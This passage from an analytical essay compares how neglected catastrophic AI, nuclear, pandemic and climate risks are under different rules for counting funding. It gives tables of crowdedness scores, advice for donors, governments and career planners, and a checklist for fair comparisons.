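Researchers have studied the problem of mixed budgets more systematically for biological risk. For years a group at what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security went through US federal budgets for civilian biodefence, which means protecting the public from biological attacks. They separated two kinds of programme:

- **Single-purpose programmes** exist only for biodefence.
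- **Multi-purpose programmes** have other goals too, such as ordinary public health, hospital readiness or research on natural infections.

In the early 2010s, the annual budget requests examined totalled between $5 billion and $7 billion, and only about a tenth of that was for single-purpose programmes. Later editions covered health security more widely, including flu pandemics and chemical and radiological emergencies, so their totals aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

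An assessor can count single-purpose spending in full and apply a weight to multi-purpose spending, as with direct and indirect effort. The table uses a $6.5 billion budget, a tenth of it single-purpose, and applies three different weights to the rest.

| Weight for multi-purpose programmes | Resource total | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.65 billion | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | $1.2 billion | 3.8 |
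| 1 | $6.5 billion | 2.4 |

Counting everything at full value lowers the score by two points compared with counting single-purpose programmes alone. Most of that drop occurs as the weight rises above 0.1. The assessor needs to know whether the right weight is closer to 0.1 or to 1, but not whether it is 0.05 or 0.1.

Resources meant only for biodefence aren't always relevant to the worst pandemics. A stockpile of anthrax vaccine is purely for biodefence, but it should get a low weight in a total for worst-case pandemics, because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person and so an anthrax attack couldn't become a pandemic. A factory that can switch quickly to making a new flu vaccine should get a fairly high weight even though it has several uses, because one of them is responding to a virus designed to kill as many people as possible.

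That narrower total is much smaller than the whole budget. 80,000 Hours guesses that quality-adjusted spending on preventing pandemics is in a similar range to its $1 billion figure for nuclear risk. This guess is looser than the nuclear figure because the nuclear profile mentions it only for comparison.

People disagree mainly about how much ordinary public health should count. Those who would give it a high weight say that a laboratory network built to track flu would also detect an engineered virus, and that nurses and hospital beds are useful in any outbreak. Those who prefer a low weight reply that preparing for the worst pandemics requires things that ordinary health systems have little reason to fund, such as protective equipment good enough to keep power stations staffed while a deadly virus spreads, or checks on who orders dangerous DNA. Each side is right about some programmes,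 so a practical test is whether a programme would still help against a pathogen that existing vaccines and drugs don't stop. Disease surveillance passes this test, but a campaign to raise measles vaccination mostly fails it.

The total can depend heavily on the weight given to health aid. By March 2026 the State Department had signed agreements with 24 countries or partners for more than $12.5 billion in planned American assistance from 2026 to 2030, or about $2.5 billion a year. Little of this is specifically for worst-case pandemics. A weight of 1% would add $25 million a year to the total, and a weight of 10% would add $250 million.

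Current US security budgets include some more direct work on biological risk, but the spending is hard to count. Cooperative Threat Reduction includes a Biological Threat Reduction Program as well as nuclear and chemical work, and the Department of War gives only the combined figure, $282.8 million for 2026. The State Department's nonproliferation aid supports the treaty that bans biological weapons, again without a separate amount. An assessor who counted both budget lines in full toward nuclear risk and again toward biological risk would count $573 million twice.

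Philanthropy is easier to count and has grown. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports more than $150 million for biosecurity so far in 2026. That amount alone scores 5.6 and is about five times what all donors give for nuclear risk. It is also more likely than most government money to be aimed at the worst pandemics, because the funder chose the field for its catastrophic risk. But adding this money to $1 billion of quality-adjusted government spending lowers the score by only 0.1 points. As with nuclear risk, the more useful total depends on the decision. A donor who wants to fund a neglected technology should look at what Coefficient Giving already supports, while an official deciding where to work should give more weight to the government total.

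### Climate risk: three totals for three problems

80,000 Hours estimates that spending on climate change is in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Estimates that count every relevant investment are higher. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance for 2023. Most of it was investment in energy and transport, such as wind farms, solar panels, railways and electric cars.

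Donors give far less. ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks climate philanthropy, estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to limit climate change in 2023. That is still at least 300 times what donors give for nuclear risk.

Spending on research into extreme warming, such as whether ice sheets could collapse suddenly or several major harvests could fail at once, is harder to total because it usually comes from general climate science budgets. The table uses an invented figure of $100 million to show where this spending might fall.

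| What the total covers | Amount per year | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | $1.9 trillion | −2.6 |
| Climate philanthropy | $9–16 billion | 2.1 to 1.6 |
| Research on extreme warming (invented figure) | $100 million | 6.0 |

The scores are more than eight points apart, although someone could describe any of the three totals as money for climate change.

The argument for counting all climate finance is that a wind farm cuts emissions whatever the investor's motive, so a donor with an extra dollar has to compete with everything investors have already built. The argument against is that most of the money also buys something other than lower emissions, as when a family pays $40,000 for an electric car mainly because it wants a car.

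One way to separate the two is to count only the extra cost of the clean option. If a solar farm costs $100 million and a gas plant with the same output would cost $70 million, the assessor would count $30 million. Counting the same 30% share of all climate finance would give $570 billion and a score of −1.5. But this method fails when clean technology becomes cheaper than the alternative, because the extra cost of a solar farm is then zero or less, even though it cuts emissions as much as before. An assessor who used extra cost alone would conclude that climate change was becoming more neglected just as investors started to address it for profit.

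Climate change as a whole is crowded under every reasonable rule for counting resources, because any total between $200 billion and $1.9 trillion scores between −0.6 and −2.6 on the scale.

The philanthropic total suits the narrower decision of whether to fund campaigns, policy research or early support for an unpopular technology. Owners of wind farms have no reason to pay for such work, so their spending can be left out, but public money that does pay for it should be included.

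How large a funding cut looks depends on the total it is compared with, as a recent change in American policy shows. In 2025 the United States put $125 million into the Clean Technology Fund and $150.2 million into the Global Environment Facility, which also pays for other environmental work. The State Department's 2027 budget request includes nothing for either. Losing the combined $275 million would cut total climate finance by about 0.01%, but replacing it would take a donation equal to 2% to 3% of all climate philanthropy.

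Any cut in emissions makes extreme warming less likely. Closing a coal plant early, for example, reduces both moderate and extreme warming. Some people argue that only money aimed at extreme warming should count, because ordinary climate policy is designed around more likely outcomes. But leaving out all general emissions cuts would make extreme warming look far more neglected than it is, unless the assessor also lowered solvability to account for those cuts.

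Future spending is another reason to doubt a tiny total. If scientists came to expect much more warming by 2100, governments would probably spend more on preventing and surviving it. An assessor should count some of that money now, but only the part that would fund work that can wait. Governments can build sea walls over decades as the water rises. If they started breeding crops for a hotter world only after harvests had begun to fail, they would have less time, so today's spending is a better guide for that kind of research.

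## Comparing AI risk with other risks by the same rules

A fair comparison of neglectedness applies the same counting rule to every risk. The table below compares the risks under each of four rules. Each cell gives a range in billions of dollars a year, followed by the crowdedness scores for the two ends of that range. A higher score means fewer resources.

| Risk | Philanthropy only | All spending whose stated purpose is the risk | All relevant spending, weighted | All relevant spending, unweighted |
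|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.4–1.9 (3.7 to 3.4) | 1.8–6.4 (3.5 to 2.4) | 1.8–7.5 (3.5 to 2.2) | 22–107 (1.3 to −0.1) |
| Nuclear | 0.025–0.045 (7.2 to 6.7) | 0.26–0.51 (5.2 to 4.6) | 0.29–3.3 (5.1 to 3.0) | 72–129 (0.3 to −0.2) |
| Biological | 0.15–0.25 (5.6 to 5.2) | 0.8–5.7 (4.2 to 2.5) | 1.0–10.5 (4.0 to 2.0) | 27–130 (1.1 to −0.2) |
| Climate | 12–18 (1.9 to 1.5) | 70–820 (0.3 to −1.8) | 210–840 (−0.6 to −1.8) | 2,000–2,100 (−2.6) |

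The first three rows cover catastrophic AI risk, nuclear war, and pandemics bad enough to threaten civilisation. The climate row covers climate change as a whole, because no good total exists for extreme warming alone. Most figures are for 2025 or 2026, but the climate philanthropy figure is for 2024 and some of the biological figures are older.

### What each column contains

These ranges count only philanthropy. The AI range is the corrected one for donors' commitments in 2026. The top of the nuclear range matches the $45 million a year in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. The biological range starts at the $150 million that Coefficient Giving has reported so far in 2026. The upper end assumes that pace continues for the full year and adds a guess of $50 million for other donors. For climate, ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals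 gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change.

Under the **stated purpose** rule, the AI cell adds company safety work, at least $40 million of government research grants, and $100 million to $400 million for academics outside the usual safety organisations. The nuclear cell adds the two US arms control budget lines. The biological cell adds programmes that exist only for biodefence. Its low end uses US budgets from the early 2010s. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by 80,000 Hours, puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, and the high end assumes that a tenth of this is still single-purpose. For both nuclear and biological risk, the low end counts only US government spending, and the high end assumes that all other governments together spend as much as the US.

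The climate range is wide because many kinds of government spending can count as climate spending. The low end is philanthropy plus $58.7 billion in grants, cheap loans and equity from rich countries to poorer ones. That figure comes from India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to the UN climate body. The high end includes all public climate finance, about $800 billion. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) reports a total of just over $2 trillion for 2024, of which more than $1.2 trillion was private.

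This comparison **weights** spending when informed people disagree about whether it reduces or increases a risk. Capabilities research and nuclear weapons are both examples, so both get the same weight, from 0% to 1%. ICAN, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, puts world spending on them at $118.8 billion in 2025 (*2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*). For capabilities research, the high end assumes $100 billion a year.

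The low figure for biological risk is a guess by Gregory Lewis, who reduced billions of dollars of annual spending to about $1 billion to allow for its quality. The high figure includes all spending on single-purpose programmes and 10% of spending on other biodefence programmes. The climate range is 10% to 40% of the $2.1 trillion that Climate Policy Initiative estimates for 2025.

The **unweighted** column counts the same categories at full value. For AI, the low end includes only the $20 billion a year that Anthropic may spend on research compute, and the high end includes the assumed $100 billion. The $20 billion is also a guess, so the AI cell is an illustration. The $130 billion for biological risk is an April 2024 estimate of global spending on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. It is probably too high, because it assumes that governments in general devote about 1% of their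 health spending to biosecurity.

### How the ranking changes

Nuclear risk is clearly the most neglected of the four if we count only philanthropy, and AI comes third. If we count spending by its stated purpose, nuclear risk still ranks first, but AI and biological risk become hard to separate. If we apply weights, the ranges for all three overlap. If we count everything at full value, nuclear risk is no longer ahead, and the middle of its range is slightly below those of the other two.

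Climate change is the least neglected under every rule, so a rough count is enough to tell whether AI safety is more neglected than climate change as a whole.

The score for nuclear risk depends most on which rule is used. It falls by about seven points across the table, while the AI score falls by less than four. The nuclear score falls this much because donors give tens of millions of dollars, whereas governments spend over $100 billion on the weapons.

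Under any one rule, the neglectedness scores of AI, nuclear and biological risk differ by at most about 3.5 points. 80,000 Hours requires a difference of four points for a confident ranking, so neglectedness alone isn't enough to rank the three confidently. 80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01%. An assessor who put the risk from AI at 1% would give AI four more points for scale than nuclear war, which would outweigh nuclear risk's lead in the philanthropy column.

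### One AI figure and two opposite conclusions

The donors in Manifund's table gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025, which scores 4.5 for neglectedness. Philanthropy for nuclear risk is often put at $30 million, which scores 7.0. On these figures AI safety gets 19 times as much, so nuclear risk looks far more neglected. But 80,000 Hours thinks governments spend $10 billion on reducing nuclear risk, and compared with that, AI safety looks 18 times more neglected. The reversal comes entirely from the nuclear score, which falls five points to 2.0 when we count government spending instead of philanthropy.

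The first comparison at least uses philanthropy for both risks, but the years don't match. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a Founders Pledge guide written in the second year of the war in Ukraine, gives $30 million as the annual funding that would remain once the MacArthur Foundation had left, so the figure describes about 2023. With Longview's newer figure of $45 million and the corrected AI total of $512 million for 2025, the ratio of AI to nuclear funding is 11. With the AI total for 2026, it is 37.

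Comparisons can also become outdated as spending changes. The nuclear profile from 80,000 Hours still compares $30 million for nuclear risk with "at least $50 million" for AI, a ratio of less than two. Donors are now committing about 33 times that $50 million for AI.

### Other mismatches and how to spot them

A comparison between two risks is suspect if it counts donations for one and government budgets for the other. 80,000 Hours calls AI safety and governance more neglected than biosecurity. That is correct if biosecurity spending includes the whole US biodefence budget and AI safety spending excludes capabilities research. But the claim is wrong if only philanthropy is counted, because AI safety receives roughly eight times as much philanthropic funding as biosecurity.

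Differences in scope are harder to see because the labels may sound alike. AI safety usually means preventing catastrophes, whereas most climate totals include spending on every wind farm and electric car. The climate row above therefore works only with an estimate of the harm from all warming. Multiplying it instead by the small chance of human extinction from extreme warming would make climate work look far worse than it is.

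India's submission objects to a similar mismatch. Rich countries have agreed to lead in providing poorer ones with $300 billion a year by 2035. A total of $2 trillion does not show that they have met this goal, because 85% of that money was raised within the country that used it. The total also records commitments, so some of the money has yet to be spent.

The comparison also depends on who counts as a donor. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* reports $6 billion for 2024, which seems to cover foundations alone, while the wider range includes individuals. Most of the AI total comes from large funders, so the $6 billion is the closer match. Using it moves climate philanthropy from about 1.7 to 2.4.

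Estimates of funding for the same field in the same year can differ. For 2018, Longview Philanthropy found $51.9 million of nuclear philanthropy in a grants database and $81 million in a consultancy's estimate. The 0.4-point difference is too small to affect any ranking in the table, but large enough to create a false trend if someone takes one year's figure from one source and another year's from the other.

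Old figures cause the largest errors in fast-growing fields. A year-old total for AI philanthropy is too low by a factor of three, which changes the neglectedness score by one point. Climate finance grew by an estimated 2% to 3% in 2025, so last year's figure is nearly as good as this year's.

Weights distort a comparison when an assessor applies them to only one risk. Suppose the assessor leaves capabilities research out of the unweighted AI total because most of it has nothing to do with safety, but keeps spending on nuclear weapons in the nuclear total. The AI range drops to $2.1–6.8 billion, and AI looks about 25 times more neglected than nuclear risk. If the assessor also leaves out weapons spending, the nuclear range is $3–10 billion and the two risks look similarly neglected.

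80,000 Hours compares its quality-adjusted total for nuclear risk with hundreds of billions of unadjusted dollars for climate change, which is a mild version of this mistake. Its conclusion still holds, because even a tenth of all climate finance is about $200 billion. The same mistake would be more serious in a comparison between AI and biological risk, where a factor of ten can change which one ranks as more neglected.

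Risks can be treated equally even if the work on them is weighted differently. The table gives public health programmes a weight of 10% and capabilities research at most 1%, because more of the public health work helps with the risk in question. Someone who thinks 1% is too low for capabilities research can raise it to 10%. The high end for AI then becomes $16.5 billion, which scores 1.6.

### Safety spending as a share of capabilities spending

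People often argue that AI safety is neglected because companies spend much more on making AI systems capable than on making them safe. The middle estimate of safety spending under the stated-purpose rule is $3.3 billion, about one-thirtieth of the $100 billion assumed for capabilities.

The ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending doesn't measure how neglected safety work is. If both amounts doubled, the ratio would stay at 1 to 30, but an extra dollar of safety work would do about half as much good. If companies halved their capabilities spending, the ratio would improve to 1 to 15 without anyone doing more safety research.

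Supporters of the ratio can reply that more capable systems need more safety work. A developer that releases ten models has more to test than one that releases two. But this doesn't rescue the ratio as a measure of neglectedness. Let S be safety spending and C capabilities spending, and suppose that what matters is how well safety keeps up:

progress = k · ln(S ÷ C) = k · ln S − k · ln C.

The value of one more dollar of safety work is then k ÷ S. Capabilities spending, C, makes the situation worse but does not affect this value. If capabilities spending also makes a catastrophe more likely, that effect belongs in the estimate of scale.

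The ratio does help in choosing between slowing AI development and funding safety research. In this model, preventing a dollar of capabilities spending is worth k ÷ C, which is S ÷ C times as much as adding a dollar of safety work. At a ratio of 1 to 30, a campaign to slow AI development has to prevent more than $30 of capabilities spending for each dollar it costs to do more good than funding safety research. A successful campaign for regulation might do that easily. However, the model gives every dollar of capabilities spending the same weight, although a dollar spent on a frontier AI system is probably more dangerous than one spent on a shopping assistant.

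The share of its resources that a company uses for safety is also some evidence of its priorities. Anthropic, for example, said it used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July. But a donor still needs the absolute amount to judge how neglected safety is.

Nuclear risk has a similar ratio. According to Longview Philanthropy, the United States spends about $2.3 billion a year on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction, and plans to spend $946 billion on nuclear forces over a decade. On an annual basis, that is a ratio of about 1 to 41. Halving the planned spending on nuclear forces would double the ratio and might well make the world safer, but it wouldn't add any money for arms control, safeguards or threat reduction.

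### Which rule suits a donor

The philanthropy column is the right place for a donor to start. Longview describes philanthropy as paying for risk-reduction work that governments and militaries can't or won't do. Spending on warheads doesn't use up opportunities for that work. A $1 million grant raises nuclear philanthropy by 2.2% but AI philanthropy by only 0.06%.

A large government budget may even be a reason to give. In the early 1990s, philanthropists helped develop the idea behind Cooperative Threat Reduction, and the US government then paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Founders Pledge advises nuclear donors to seek this kind of leverage through policy advocacy and to look for strategies that others neglect.

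The philanthropy column is misleading when somebody else would do the same work. For example, it leaves out safety teams at AI companies, which matter to a donor who funds research on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. The donor should therefore add any public or company money that could pay for the particular project. The addition is small for informal talks between American and Chinese experts, but it could double the total for technical AI safety.

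### Which rule suits a government

Governments should use the weighted column, since they can pay for things that donors can't and can move money between their own programmes. A stockpile of reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, according to 80,000 Hours. That is $2.5 billion a year, at least ten times the $150 million to $250 million that donors give for catastrophic biological risk, so the exact philanthropic total hardly matters to a finance ministry considering the purchase.

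Unweighted budgets can falsely reassure officials. US biodefence spending rose from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, but those totals don't show whether any of the increase paid for respirators.

Officials who want to protect a programme can give it a high weight, so someone outside the department should set the weights.

### Which rule suits someone choosing a career

Someone planning a career may work for a nonprofit, a company and a government at different times, so the stated-purpose column is the best place to start. They should look at headcounts as well as money. About 2,100 people work directly on AI safety, which gives a neglectedness score of 5.4. For nuclear risk, 80,000 Hours' rough figure of 20,000 people gives a score of 3.4, while counting only the staff of three of the largest nonprofits, about 70 people in total, gives 8.3. A diplomat and a nonprofit researcher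 could reach opposite conclusions about how crowded the nuclear field is and both be right about their own prospects.

A count of the people working on a problem doesn't show how many may soon need to be replaced. About 40% of employees at the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads are eligible for retirement, and many people in the field warn that too few young people are joining. A field's size can also change a great deal during a career, so someone who starts training in AI safety now may enter a much larger field in five years.

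Personal fit often matters more than any of these counts. If a biologist would achieve ten times as much in pandemic prevention as in AI safety, the difference is worth two points, which is more than the gap between the midpoints of the two ranges under the stated-purpose rule. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about people with a background in biology, although it considers AI risk somewhat more pressing.

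### A checklist for comparisons

Anyone publishing a comparison can work through these steps, and a reader can use them to check someone else's.

1. State the decision that the comparison is for, and choose the rule to suit it.
2. Define each risk, and use the same definition for its resources and its scale. If one row has to be broader than the others, say so beside the figure.
3. Put the year next to every total, along with whether it records payments, commitments or forecasts. Update the fastest-growing field first.
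4. List which donors, governments and companies each total includes. If one row covers the world and another only the United States, adjust one of them or widen the range.
5. Find the counterpart of every doubtful category. If capabilities research counts for AI, decide whether weapons count for nuclear risk.
6. Publish the weights and the unweighted totals. Where the weights differ between risks, give the reason.
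7. Mark guesses and invented figures, and show both ends of each range.
8. Recalculate the ranking under at least one other reasonable rule. If the order changes, report both results.
9. Convert the gap into points on the crowdedness scale, and check whether plausible differences in scale or solvability could outweigh it.

A reader with only a minute should ask who spent the money in each total, and in which year.
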